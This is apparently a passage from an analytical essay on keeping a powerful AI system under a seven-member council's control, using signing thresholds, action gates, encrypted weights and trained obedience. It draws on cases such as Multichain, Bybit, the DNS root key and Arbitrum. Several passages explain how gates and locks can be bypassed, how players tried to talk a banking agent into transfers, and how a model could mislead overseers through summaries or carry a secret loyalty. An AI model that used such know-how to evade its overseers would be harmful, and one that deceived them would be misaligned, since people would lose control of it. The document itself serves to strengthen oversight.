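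The body that appoints a member could also be required to consent to her removal. The gate would accept a new judge only with a signature from the judicial council, and a new opposition leader only with one from the legislature. Four members could no longer expel the other three by their votes alone. The patron would keep the seats he fills but gain no others. This remedy depends on the appointing bodies staying independent. A legislature can also consent after the fact, as Pakistan's did with a backdated change to its National Command Authority.

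A member's death needs a different procedure, because a bloc can benefit from leaving the seat empty. Under a fixed threshold of five, three unfilled seats leave the council unable to act. With a joint key, this is permanent, since fewer than k holders can neither sign with the key nor reshare it. To avoid this, the gate's list would name a successor for each seat in advance, and the successor's key would become active once a court certifies the death, without a council vote.

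The successor should come from the same appointing body as the member she replaces. Otherwise, a patron whose candidate is next in line gains a vote by having the member killed. Separate keys are also important here because the gate can reject a successor's key until the court's certificate arrives, whereas a spare share of a joint key works from the day she receives it.

A council of seven could combine these rules by requiring five votes, the appointing body's signature and a 30-day wait to remove a living member, but only the court's certificate to replace a dead one. Neither the patron's three members nor any four members could then remove an opponent by themselves. The patron's three votes would still be enough to block the removal of his own members. The founders could prevent that by letting the appointing body dismiss its own member without the council's approval, but the head of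 government would then decide whether to dismiss their own appointees.

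## What makes the AI system obey only authorized orders

A signature from a threshold scheme such as FROST proves that k key shares took part in signing one exact text. It doesn't make the AI system obey that text, and it doesn't show that the signers understood it. Engineers can tie the system to the council's approval by building a gate that blocks unapproved actions, locking the system with a key that only the council can release, or training the system to follow authorized orders and refuse the rest.

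### A gate, a lock and a trained habit

The gate described so far checks orders before they reach the AI system. It stops outsiders from giving the system orders, but it doesn't control what the system does unprompted or how it carries out a valid order. A second gate, between the system and the machines it controls, can check those actions. The system requests an action, such as moving vehicle 112, and attaches the order that permits it. The gate passes the request on only if the two match. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes similar software for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act through other software. The software checks every action before it happens, usually within about 53 milliseconds, and refuses any action whose permission is missing or unreadable.

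A gate that checks the AI system's outgoing commands works only if every command must pass through it. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes that the tools accept connections only from the gate. On the armoured vehicles, the motor controllers would ignore any command that lacked the gate's signature. But anyone who controls the software in which an agent runs can bypass the check, as Uchibeke acknowledges. The custodian can therefore undo a gate without the AI system's help. The Soviet General Staff may have had a comparable second route to the missiles in 1991.

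A lock can also prevent the system from starting without the council's approval. The developers encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run, and split the decryption key among the council's members, as with a signing key. To start the system, k members send their parts of the key to a sealed chip in the data centre, after the chip proves to them which software it is running. The chip decrypts the weights internally and runs the model. The disks hold only encrypted weights, so a thief who takes them can't run the model.

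This enforces the council's decision to switch the system on, but not its individual orders. Unless there is also a gate, the running system takes instructions from anyone who can reach it. The council could reduce this risk by setting the chip to require new approval every day. A captor who seized the data centre could then use the system for at most a day, but a deadlock of more than a day would switch it off. Hourly approval would limit him to an hour, but four members would each have to approve 8,760 times a year. They would soon automate their approvals, so a program would make the decision instead of the members.

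Anyone with an unencrypted copy of the weights can run the model without the council, and the team that trained it starts with such a copy. If too many members lose their parts of the key, nobody can start the system again, much as nobody could read the IACR's ballots.

Only training affects what the system itself chooses to do. Developers can reward a model for refusing unapproved orders and for asking when an approved one is unclear, so training can cover situations the gate's designers didn't anticipate. But training only makes this behavior more likely. Uchibeke notes that attackers can override it with carefully written input, and that changing it means retraining the model. A model trained to obey seven named people would need retraining whenever one of them left, so it would be better to train it to rely on the gate's decision.

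| | What it enforces | What it doesn't prevent | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | No action that passes through it takes effect without a matching order | Bad choices within a valid order | Whoever runs the gate or the machines behind it |
| Lock | The system doesn't run unless k members agree | Unapproved instructions while it runs | Whoever has an unencrypted copy or can open the chip |
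| Training | The system tends to refuse unapproved orders | Mistakes and persuasion | Whoever can retrain it |

### What four models did with invalid approvals

An October 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues tested a trained habit and a gate on the same tasks. In a typical task, a message claimed that somebody had approved an expense. The claim was true in one version of each task and false in the other, but the model saw the same message in both. It could request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. A separate program then checked whether enough authorized signers had approved that claim for that action recently enough.

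In one part of the study, the claim was false and the attached proof of approval was invalid. Each model went through 240 such trials, built from 48 tasks.

| Model | Trials in which it requested the action | Share | Actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 125 | 52.1% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 130 | 54.2% | 0 |

The zeros in the last column were certain in advance because the researchers wrote the program to reject invalid proofs. They illustrate a gate's purpose but are not evidence that a real gate would have no faults. The requests are more informative, because the gate had to stop two of the models more than half the time. A council that bought either model and used it without the gate would have had almost no protection.

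Claude's record doesn't make the gate unnecessary either. No requests in 240 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and these trials provide less evidence than that because they reuse the same tasks. If each of the 300 vehicles received one forged order a day and the vehicles obeyed 1% of them, three vehicles a day would act on a forged order on average.

Models also can't detect every defect that makes a proof invalid. A model can read a date in a message, but it can't tell by reading whether a signature is mathematically valid. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues introduced ten kinds of defect, and only an old proof presented again consistently reduced requests, by 73 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40 for Claude, 33 for Nemotron and 3 for Llama.

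Signatures can make a model less careful. When the researchers added a signed delegation of authority to a false claim, Claude and Nemotron chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase was about the same for true claims, so the signature made the models more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

A gate also does not check whether a claim is true, which is why every false claim with enough compromised signers passed in the earlier experiment with Llama 4 Maverick. If four council members sign an order because of a false intelligence report, their signatures are still valid and the vehicles move.

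The system can also fail by not acting on a valid order. In another part of the study, under a 2-of-3 rule, Claude chose the protected action in only 0.8% of the trials in which the claim was true. Zhu and colleagues say this may make the model less useful. For a council, it would be a deadlock that no member caused. A gate can't fix this because it can block an action but can't make the system perform one.

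The study's tasks were artificial, and its guarantees assume that signers control their keys independently, that the checking program is sound and that every protected action passes through it. The study also provides little evidence about whether a refused model would look for a way round the gate. After each of the 257 refusals, the researchers told the model the true situation and gave it one more turn, and it always chose a safe step. A system that had hours to act and received no such correction might behave differently.

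Uchibeke reports a larger gap from a public contest in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. When the gate's policy allowed almost any transfer, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize. But the strictest policy had a spending limit of zero, so the gate could not approve any transfer. The contest shows that persuading a model doesn't get a request past the gate, but a council needs a gate that also lets authorized orders through. Players also chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that sells the software.

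### One account behind every key share

All these guarantees assume that different people control the key shares. That assumption failed at Multichain, a service that moved digital money between blockchains and held its customers' assets under a key split among several computers. In the Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), a customer argued that Multichain's terms had promised computers "incapable of one-person control".

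The computers that held the key shares ran on the personal cloud account of the chief executive, known as Zhaojun. Chinese police detained him on 21 May 2023 and took his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases, according to Blockworks' *Multichain*. The Block reported that the colleagues who normally signed transactions lost their access. They could not repair the service until early June, when they regained access using information on his home computer.

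On 7 July someone moved about $130 million out of the system. Web3 Is Going Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* reports that the company blamed an unknown party. Two days later Zhaojun's sister moved what was left into wallets she controlled, which the company described as an attempt to save it. Web3 Is Going Great puts her transfer at about $107 million and The Block at $220 million. Blockworks attributes the withdrawals to Zhaojun and his sister together, which doesn't fit the company's account. Police detained her on 13 July, and Multichain closed.

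The Singapore High Court awarded the customer about $2.2 million. Multichain didn't take part in the case, so the judge gave the facts mainly as the customer asserted them and made no finding on their merits. But according to the judgment, Multichain had admitted in a public post that its chief executive had control.

One account caused a deadlock in May and made a capture possible in July. Splitting the key gave no protection against whoever had the account. A council can find this weakness by listing which key shares each person and each account can open. Anyone who can open k shares, or who controls an account that can, can command the system alone. If losing one person or account would leave fewer than k shares available, that person's arrest or that account's failure would freeze the council.

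Hosting members' signing devices in shared data centres can weaken a 4-of-7 rule in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose one data centre hosts three of the seven devices and two others host two each. No single data centre holds four shares, and if one is lost, the other two still hold at least four. But anyone who can subvert two data centres can also reach four, so against such an attacker the rule is really 2-of-3. Members can avoid this problem by keeping their own devices, provided no administrator can open them remotely, but they then have to guard the devices themselves.

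### Three signers and one false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in the largest theft of digital money on record, although the keys stayed with their owners. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet, made by a company called Safe, that required at least three signers for each transaction.

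The investigators traced the attack to Safe. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes an interim report by the security firm Sygnia, which found that the hackers had apparently compromised a Safe developer's machine. They then added code to the web page where customers reviewed transactions. The code targeted only Bybit's wallets, and the hackers kept to the developer's normal working hours to avoid notice, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Bybit says that Sygnia and a second firm, Verichains, found no sign of a breach in its own systems. Bybit had hired both firms, but Safe also acknowledged that the intrusion was on its side.

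The signers saw a routine transfer between two of Bybit's wallets, but the transaction they signed gave thieves control of the sending wallet. It replaced the wallet's program with one containing hidden functions for emptying it, according to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and later said the transaction had been disguised, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

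For a council, the equivalent is approving a change to the gate's list of public keys while the screen shows an order to move vehicles. Every signature is genuine. Requiring five or seven signers would have helped only if one of them had checked the transaction some other way, because the added signers would otherwise have seen the same false page.

Each member's signing device should work out for itself what an order will do and show the result on its own screen, without relying on the page where the order was drafted. If four of seven members must approve an order, no maker should supply devices to more than three of them, or one compromised factory could produce a majority of approvals for orders nobody has read. This requires at least three makers, supplying, for example, three, two and two members. With that split, no single maker can freeze the council either, because at least four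 members have devices from other makers and can still sign.

During the waiting period before an order takes effect, an office under a different custodian could decode the signed text and send every member a plain statement of its effects. If the statement mentions new keys and the members remember approving a road march, they would have a few hours to object. This check would not work for an order that has to take effect at once.

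If the AI system drafts the orders and summarises them for busy members, the members may approve an order after reading only the summary. A system with a reason to mislead the council could then do so through the summary, without forging anything. The members should therefore read the exact text that the gate will enforce, which is practical only if the text is short.

### What an order leaves to the system

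Even members who read an honest screen approve only a text, and a vague one such as "secure the capital" leaves nearly everything to the AI system. Racioppi has designed a format for narrower permissions, which he calls mandates after the contract in civil law by which one person acts for another. The gate refuses any action that the mandate doesn't list. An order for the 300 vehicles might look like this:

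| Part of the mandate | The order for the vehicles |
|---|---|
| Who grants it | The council, with four valid approvals |
| Who may use it | The AI system with the approved fingerprint |
| Permitted action and limits | Move the 300 listed vehicles on four named roads, at up to 50 km/h |
| Total allowed | One journey there and one back for each vehicle |
| Needs a person's confirmation | Leaving the named roads |
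| Forbidden | Firing any weapon |
| Valid | From 06:00 on Monday to 06:00 on Thursday |
| Passing it on | Other AI systems may receive part of this permission, never more |

The council can withdraw a mandate early by signing a cancellation. A gate that hasn't received a recent list of cancellations blocks every action, so nobody can keep a cancelled mandate in force by cutting the gate's connection. However, an enemy can also halt the vehicles by jamming the radio.

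Racioppi keeps the limits to simple tests, such as whether a number is within a range or a name is on a list, so that each decision has a short explanation. The gate therefore can't enforce an instruction like "use no more force than necessary". He writes that the limits "bound authority, not judgment", and that a compromised agent could still use everything its mandate grants. His system is still under construction, and he has no test results yet.

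Members should therefore judge an order by the worst use the gate would allow. The order in the table forbids shooting, but 300 armoured vehicles can still drive slowly along permitted roads, stop outside the legislature and block every entrance. A limit on where vehicles may stop would prevent that, but someone has to foresee a problem before they can write a limit against it.

Uchibeke warns that a gate that checks each action separately can miss a forbidden result built from permitted steps. If the system may move up to ten vehicles at a time for maintenance without asking the council, it could bring all 300 to the capital in thirty trips. The gate therefore has to keep a running total. This is harder when the system divides the work among other AI systems, since ten helpers that may each move ten vehicles could move a hundred unless they share one counter. Racioppi lists the interaction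 between quotas and delegation among his unsolved design problems.

Narrow orders also take more of the members' time. If each group of ten vehicles needs its own approved route, one deployment takes 30 orders and 120 signatures. A member approving 30 orders in an afternoon may stop reading them closely, which would leave the council with less control than a single, slightly broader order would give it. The problem is worse in combat, because nobody can list the targets beforehand. In combat orders, the council can limit the area, the duration and the number of weapons, but must leave the rest to the system's training and to the officers who supervise it.

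An expiry date stops the system from acting on old permissions, but it doesn't undo what the system has already done. When an order expires at 06:00 on Thursday, the gate stops passing movement commands, and any vehicles still in the capital stay there. The original order therefore has to include their return, with a margin for delay. If the system fails to return them, the council needs soldiers who can drive them away.

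### Who can retrain the system

Retraining a model may remove its trained obedience, but a gate outside the model still works. Forethought points out that any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could produce a version that acts against its original rules, and that technical staff often fine-tune models in their ordinary research. In its report on coups, Forethought considers insiders the most significant threat, especially senior executives who can demand access, and calls for more research on how to defend against them.

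Forethought suggests dividing the work so that tampering with the model would require several people to conspire. Different teams would write the model's rules, turn them into training data and run the training, and more than one person would review all the code. Developers would need several people's permission to use a version without safeguards, or they could avoid making such versions. Forethought concedes that two people could still agree to write and approve malicious code, and that many of these measures would slow the work.

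If the gate checks the model's fingerprint, nobody can swap in a retrained model without the council's consent. The fingerprint should cover both the model's weights and the standing instructions it reads before each task, because changing those instructions can redirect the model without any training.

A matching fingerprint shows that a model hasn't changed since approval, but not what it learned in training. Like Bybit's signers, council members who approve a new model's fingerprint can't see what they are really approving. A better screen wouldn't help them, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's loyalties from its weights, so they have to rely on auditors. Forethought cites an experiment in which teams with access to a model's training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors therefore need the training data and code, and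 they should not answer to the people who ran the training. If AI systems do most of the training and auditing, as Forethought expects eventually, one system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors.

A thief could also retrain a stolen copy elsewhere. That copy couldn't move the vehicles, whose controllers accept commands only from the gate, but it could plan a coup or break into computers for its new owner. The lock is the best protection against this, because nobody can retrain weights they can't decrypt. A council might well set a higher threshold for retraining, but that wouldn't stop anyone who already has an unencrypted copy.

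### How much the safeguards close

Multichain and Bybit both fell short of good practice, so defenders of shared control can reasonably answer that the remedies are known. Gates can be built outside the model, members can check orders on independent displays, orders can be limited in scope and set to expire, and separate institutions can hold the keys.

A simple example gives a rough idea of how much separate custody helps. If one administrator can reach every key share and the gate, and there is a 10% chance that somebody captures him, the system has at least a 10% chance of being captured, whatever the council's threshold. Suppose instead that members keep their own devices, that two gates run by different institutions must both agree, and that two engineers from different teams must approve all training code, while each person or institution still has an independent 10% chance of capture.

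| Route to command | Who has to be captured | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The council's approvals | Four of seven members | 0.27% |
| The gates | Both operators | 1% |
| Training | Both engineers | 1% |
| At least one of these | | 2.3% |

Separating the custodians cuts the risk by more than three quarters, but it is still about eight times the figure for the council alone. Raising the council's threshold from four to five would lower the total only to 2.0%, because the members are no longer the weakest point. Adding a third gate operator and a third engineer, and requiring their agreement too, would lower it to 0.47%. Any one of the three gate operators could then freeze the system, so the trade-off between capture and deadlock would apply to them as it does to the council.

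These figures leave out orders that four honest members approve because they believe something false. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining signatures with an independent check of the facts, but they didn't test this. If an order depends on a state of emergency, the gate could look for the legislature's signed declaration, but it has no comparable record of whether the crowd at a junction is armed.

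Mechanics who service an armoured vehicle can also remove the part that checks for the gate's signature, given enough time. Putting a check in every vehicle slows them down, because they would have to remove the part 300 times to take control of 300 vehicles. But if all 300 get their software updates from one server, anyone who can sign an update can remove the check from every vehicle at once.

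## Setting different rules for different orders

The gate reads the text of every order, so it can require two signatures for one kind of order and six for another. On a council of seven, the number of members needed to issue an order and the number needed to block it add up to eight, but the council can choose a different split for each kind of order. With a single threshold, it accepts the same balance between capture and deadlock for parking the vehicles as for retraining the system that drives them.

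### When inaction is the worse mistake

A council can approve an order it should have refused, or fail to approve one it needed. The harm from failing to approve an order depends on what the AI system is doing at the time. Failing to order 300 armoured vehicles out of their bases usually does little harm, but failing to halt them once they are driving towards a crowd could kill people. The threshold for approving an order should therefore be high when doing nothing is safe and low when doing nothing is dangerous.

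The Rae-Taylor calculation favoured a 6-of-7 rule for a member who considers an unwanted order three times as bad as a blocked good one. If she instead considers blocking a good order three times as bad, she does best under 2-of-7. These figures only suggest where to start.

Stopping the system is the clearest case for a low threshold. Suppose any two of the seven members can stop it, and each member is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others. The council would then lack enough signatures only 0.0006% of the time, compared with 0.27% if stopping the system required four members and 52% if it required all seven. But a captor would also need only two members to stop the system. If each member has a 10% chance of being captured, again independently, he would control at least two of them 15% of the time.

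If two members could stop the system repeatedly, they could block every other kind of order. A stop should therefore end after a fixed time, say 72 hours, and no member should be able to sign more than one in 30 days. Two hostile members could then stop the system for only three days a month. Lifting a stop early should take six signatures. The five members who didn't sign the stop can't reach six, so at least one of the signers would have to agree. By contrast, other Minuteman crews can override one crew's inhibit vote. The founders must also define "stop", because a drone that simply stops in the air falls. For the vehicles, it could mean halting, holding fire and staying in radio contact.

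Routine tasks, such as maintenance and supply runs, suit a simple majority because wrongly approving or blocking one does no great harm. Four members can't sign for every supply run, so they can grant a standing authority, which permits a listed kind of task up to a daily limit and ends on a fixed date. If the council renews a 30-day authority every 20 days, it can be unable to act for ten days before any supply run stops. An authority without an end date would stay in force after the majority that granted it was gone, until four members signed to withdraw it.

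Nobody can undo a killing, so using force should require approval from five members and a court. "Force" has to cover more than shooting, since armed vehicles can block a parliament without firing. The definition could include cyberattacks and moving more than 20 armed vehicles outside their bases. An appendix to Forethought's report on coups groups its candidate rules by capability in a similar way, with separate headings for military, cyber, AI research and general intellectual work.

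A single duty judge who is unavailable 10% of the time would raise the chance of deadlock over the use of force from 2.6% to 12%. If any one of three judges could sign, the court would almost always be available, but a captor would have a 27% chance of controlling at least one judge. Requiring two of the three would give a 2.8% chance that too few judges are available and a 2.8% chance that a captor controls enough of them to sign.

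Nobody can gather five members and two judges while a missile is in the air, so they would have to sign a standing authority to intercept before any attack, limited to incoming weapons, one area and perhaps 90 days.

If the council does not act on a retraining order, the model it has already approved stays in place. A month's delay usually does little harm, so the rule can require six signatures and a 30-day wait. If the current model is faulty, two members can stop it, and four can restore an earlier model whose fingerprint six members approved.

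If the council does nothing about membership, the present seven members stay, which is safe unless somebody has captured one of them. Membership changes can require six signatures and 30 days, as retraining does, while four members can suspend a captured colleague for a few days. But four members could also suspend the other three, leaving nobody outside their group able to stop the system, so a suspended member should keep the right to sign a stop order.

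In an emergency, it is safer to drop the waiting period than to lower the number of required signatures, because a lower threshold makes it easier for whoever can declare an emergency to command the system. Retraining and membership changes should keep their 30-day wait even then, because the system can be stopped in the meantime.

### When the threshold falls after a long silence

If an attack kills most of the council, a fixed threshold could leave the system without a commander. One possible remedy is to lower the threshold when the council has issued no valid order for a long time. For example, an order might normally need five signatures, but only four after 14 days without a valid order and three after 28 days.

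The patron's three members can cause that silence by refusing to sign anything. After 14 days they need one outsider instead of two, which raises their chance of gaining command from 5.2% to 34%, and after 28 days they can command the system without any outsiders.

Let b be the size of a bloc, a the number of other members it can detain, k the normal threshold and k′ the lowered one. The bloc can use the fallback to take command if

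b + a ≥ n − k + 1 and b ≥ k′.

The left-hand condition means that the bloc can cause the silence, and the right-hand condition means that it can command the system afterwards. Under a 4-of-7 rule that drops to three, the patron needs to detain only one outsider and wait. If the threshold were fixed, arrests alone would never be enough to give the bloc command.

The founders should set the fallback threshold, k′, above the size of the largest bloc they fear. If that bloc has three members, k′ must be at least four. They could also start the countdown to the fallback only when members miss their signed check-ins. Members who refused to sign an order would then not count as silent, though kidnapped members still would.

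When council members are missing, replacing them is better than lowering the number of signatures required. Deputies can fill the empty seats, and until they do, the system can fall back to a safe default in which standing authorizations expire and vehicles return to base. A domestic faction that caused the absences would then gain only a halt in operations. A foreign enemy might want that halt, which is a reason to let the authorization for missile defence last longer than any other.

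### The keys at the root of the internet

The domain name system, which turns internet names into addresses, has relied on a group of key holders since 2010. Computers can check that an address is genuine by following a chain of signatures up to a single root key, which ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages through its IANA unit. The main danger in this system is inaction, because if the signatures ran out, computers that check them would reject genuine addresses worldwide.

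Davies (2020), in *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity*, describes how IANA guards the key that anchors trust in the DNS. Tamper-proof devices hold the key at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven smart-card holders from outside ICANN, and any three of them can switch a device on. Between meetings, the cards stay in deposit boxes inside a safe, and the holders keep the keys to the boxes. Other people control the building, the room and the safes.

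IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN, 11223344, on every card, so the protection comes from the guarded room and the witnesses. Recovering the master key that protects the backups takes five of seven share holders. The higher number makes sense because a recovered master key could unlock copies of the root key. Each share holder must prove once a year that she still has her share, an easy check that a council could copy.

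| | Holders needed | Losses that make it impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Routine signing | 3 of 7 | 5 |
| Recovering the master key | 5 of 7 | 3 |

The holders normally meet four times a year to sign for the next quarter, in effect granting a standing authority with an end date. Under IANA's policy, no signature is valid for more than 21 days, and none normally expires more than 180 days in the future.

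In its first ten years, as Davies tells it, IANA solved every problem on the day of the ceremony. Then in February 2020 the lock on a safe failed. Opening it took about 20 hours of drilling over two days, and the ceremony took place four days late. By April the pandemic had kept most of the holders from travelling. The designers had allowed for ceremonies with staff alone, but Davies conceded that the exact conditions for one had "not been well defined". A week before the next ceremony, the board approved a series of fallbacks, as ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record:

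| Option | Who decides to move on | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the ceremony as planned, with at least three card holders | The head of IANA Services | None given |
| Use the three holders who live in the United States | ICANN's president | 8 May |
| Use staff near Los Angeles, without the holders in the room | ICANN's board | 19 June |
| Stop signing the root | | |

ICANN used the option on 23 April near Los Angeles, where four of the seven holders had sent their credentials to four stand-ins. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the stand-ins were its own staff, and only seven people were in the secure facility. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three. Pavez (2020) announced a second ceremony of this kind for February 2021, with seven local staff and another nine months of signatures.

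The ceremony kept the internet's signatures valid, but it weakened the separation of key holders. IANA's policy requires the card holders to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, but at this ceremony ICANN's employees held enough credentials to use the key. ICANN compensated with an outside auditor, a live broadcast and remote holders who could interrupt. The exception was reasonable because nobody had caused the absences in order to benefit from them. On a council, a ministry that takes over the keys of members who can't travel would have a motive to stop them from travelling, for example by closing the airports.

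Signing ahead also gives thieves more time to steal what they need, a past participant told TechTarget. If the council signed nine months of orders in advance, whoever stored them would hold its authority for that period.

IANA can also tolerate a break-in that a council could not. Davies writes that the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace the key after a detected break-in. If a council discovers only after a coup that somebody misused its keys, replacing them would be too late.

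Even a planned replacement of the root key is slow. Computers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. ICANN published the latest key in January 2025 and scheduled the switch for 11 October 2026. By then, more than 95% of the computers reporting back had adopted it. A state with a gate in every vehicle would face the same long overlap between old and new keys. IANA completed *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) in August.

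### A council that can rewrite a blockchain

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. People who own its tokens govern it by vote, and a security council of 12 can act faster than they can. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, any nine council members can change the network's software immediately in a security emergency. Routine upgrades by the council also need nine members, but they go through several waiting periods so that users who object can withdraw their money first. An upgrade that token owners vote on typically takes at least 42 days.

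Arbitrum's council used to let nine members act immediately and seven act after 13 days, according to Tally. Arbitrum then raised the threshold for delayed actions from seven to nine, in a change that ChainSecurity audited. The higher threshold made the council harder to capture, but it also made deadlock easier, because four members can now block a routine upgrade instead of six.

Token owners elect half the council each year. A faction that won all six seats in one election could block any action, but it would need three members from the other half to act. The constitution recommends no more than three members from any one organisation, because four could veto. Nine members can expel a colleague. The threshold stays at nine when seats are empty, so with three empty, the remaining members would have to be unanimous.

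In April 2026 thieves stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, a digital-money service, and part of it reached Arbitrum. Arbitrum's council froze about $71 million of it, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* reports that nine of the 12 members voted for the freeze, the minimum required, after what one member called "countless hours" of debate.

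According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced a core program with a version that could send transactions in another user's name. It used this version to move the stolen money to a frozen address, then restored the original program. Releasing the money requires a further decision by Arbitrum's governance.

Most of the people who replied to the announcement approved of the freeze, but several worried that nine members could use the same method against any user. Arbitrum's constitution limits emergency action to true security emergencies, such as a flaw that threatens the network itself. It is less clear whether stolen money passing through the network qualifies. The software checks only signatures, so it can't decide whether something is an emergency.

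A council that commands weapons should therefore limit what an emergency order can contain, whatever reason the members give for the order. One part of Arbitrum's current rule is worth copying. In an emergency, the rule drops the wait but keeps the threshold.

### A full set of rules for seven members

The council of seven could combine these elements as follows:

| Order | Signatures | Wait | How long it lasts | Members who can block it |
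|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | None | 72 hours; one per member in 30 days | 6 |
| Routine task on a fixed list | 4 | None | Up to 30 days | 4 |
| Force | 5, and two of three duty judges | None | Up to 72 hours, or 90 days for missile defence | 3 |
| Retraining, membership, or a change to these rules | 6 | 30 days | Until the next change | 2 |

An order that fits no row of the table counts as an order to use force. Members sign separately because a joint key has only one threshold. With joint keys, the council would need four keys, one for each threshold, and each member would hold a share of every key.

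The next table compares these mixed rules with 4-of-7 for everything and unanimity for everything. In each test, the patron controls the three executive members, and each of the four outsiders and three judges has an independent 10% chance of being captured too. In the tests with arrests, the patron detains two outsiders. All three designs use separate keys.

| Test | Mixed rules | 4-of-7 for everything | Unanimity for everything |
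|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc of three: chance that the patron can command | Routine 34%; force 0.15%; retraining and membership 0.37% | 34% for every order | 0.01% for every order |
| Bloc of three: what it can freeze alone | Force, retraining and membership; the whole system for 72 hours | Nothing | Everything |
| Two arrests, captives silent | Routine 19%; the two free outsiders can still stop the system | 19% for every order; the two free outsiders can't stop the system | Nobody can issue any order |
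| Two arrests, captives sign | Routine at once; force 2.8%; retraining and membership 19%, after 30 days | Every order at once | 1% for every order |
| One member's key destroyed | All orders possible; retraining and membership need all six remaining members | All orders possible | No orders possible |
| Expelled member keeps her key | Useless once the gate's list changes, but valid during the 30-day wait | Useless once the gate's list changes | She can't be expelled without her own signature |

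The mixed rules do best when the captives sign. The patron then has five signatures. Under a 4-of-7 rule, he can replace the other members the same day and keep control for good. Under the mixed rules, he can order supply runs, but he needs judges before he can use force. The two free outsiders can also stop the system, and his five signatures aren't enough to lift the stop.

Unanimity protects best against capture in nearly every test, but it leaves the council unable to stop the system whenever one member is missing or hostile. A 4-of-7 rule works best when a key is lost or when a bloc only wants to obstruct.

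The lost key exposes a flaw in the mixed rules. If replacing it counts as a membership change, all six remaining members have to agree, so any one of them can stop her seat from voting. Giving the same person a new device should be a separate procedure, in which a court identifies her and the gate accepts her new key after a week. A thief who has the old device can use it during that week unless the council suspends the old key, and he would need one accomplice to stop the system.

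Arbitrum's council members can change their own signing keys after a delay, but procedures of this kind can interfere with one another. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Security Council Rotation Update* (2025) reports a fault in the code for removing members that could let a malicious member temporarily evade removal after an election had ended but before the new members were in place. The auditors rated the fault low in severity and hard to exploit. A council's gate should apply each removal to every list of members waiting to take effect, as well as to the current one.

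The expelled member would be more dangerous with joint keys, because old shares can still be combined after a resharing. She would need one accomplice with an old share to stop the system, three to issue a routine order and five to retrain it. If every order required four of the seven shares, three accomplices would be enough for any order.

### Who gains from a stop

The low threshold for stopping is the weakest part of the design. Two members who disagree with a policy can halt the whole system for three days, and the other five can do nothing about it. If the same AI system ran power stations or hospitals, a halt could kill people. The founders could give each function its own stop, so that halting the vehicles leaves the power stations running, but they would have to divide the functions correctly in advance.

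ENS, a naming service on the Ethereum blockchain, has faced a similar problem with its security council, which exists to cancel harmful proposals. ENS acknowledges that somebody who captured the council could cancel every proposal, including one to remove the council's power. It therefore lets anyone end that power after two years. A state could likewise let the two-member stop lapse unless the council renewed it. But renewal would be a change to the rules, which two members can block, so the patron's bloc could block renewal and wait for the safeguard to lapse.

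A stop order can also help a coup. Suppose AI-controlled vehicles guard the parliament. The defence minister and the chief of the armed forces sign a stop order, the vehicles halt and hold fire, and human soldiers drive past them. In Seoul, troops reached the National Assembly building within hours, so a 72-hour stop would be long enough. Keeping missile defence running during the stop wouldn't protect the parliament from soldiers arriving in lorries.

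The founders can reduce this danger by requiring the two signatures to come from different institutions and counting the three executive members as one institution. The patron would then need an outsider's signature to stop the system, which would reduce his chance of stopping it from certainty to 34%, while any two outsiders could still stop it. The drawback is that a head of government who discovers a real malfunction would also need a signature from outside his cabinet. That seems acceptable, since any one of four people could provide it.

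### Which rule applies

With several thresholds, members have a reason to argue about which category an order belongs to. The patron could call the deployment of 300 vehicles to the capital a training exercise, which might need four signatures, rather than a use of force, which would need five signatures and two judges. A single 4-of-7 rule for all orders would avoid that argument.

The gate can settle some of these disputes by checking an order's contents, such as the number of vehicles and the roads they will use, instead of its label. He and Yu take a similar approach with AI agents. Their software records an action's risk and the approval it requires before the evaluators vote, so the agent that proposes the action doesn't choose the rule. On the council, though, anyone who could reclassify an order could reduce the number of signatures it needs.

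The lists used to classify orders are therefore as sensitive as the thresholds. Bachmann and colleagues discuss a related problem in AI development, where people's preferences might deserve different weights at different stages. They want those weights to be chosen democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Here, a legislature could debate and publish the first lists, and later changes would require six signatures and 30 days.

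Fixed lists will still fit some events badly. If a flood came at night, the limit of 20 vehicles would make the head of government find five members and two judges before 200 armoured vehicles could carry people to safety. The founders could add evacuations to the routine list, but the patron could then call his deployment an evacuation.
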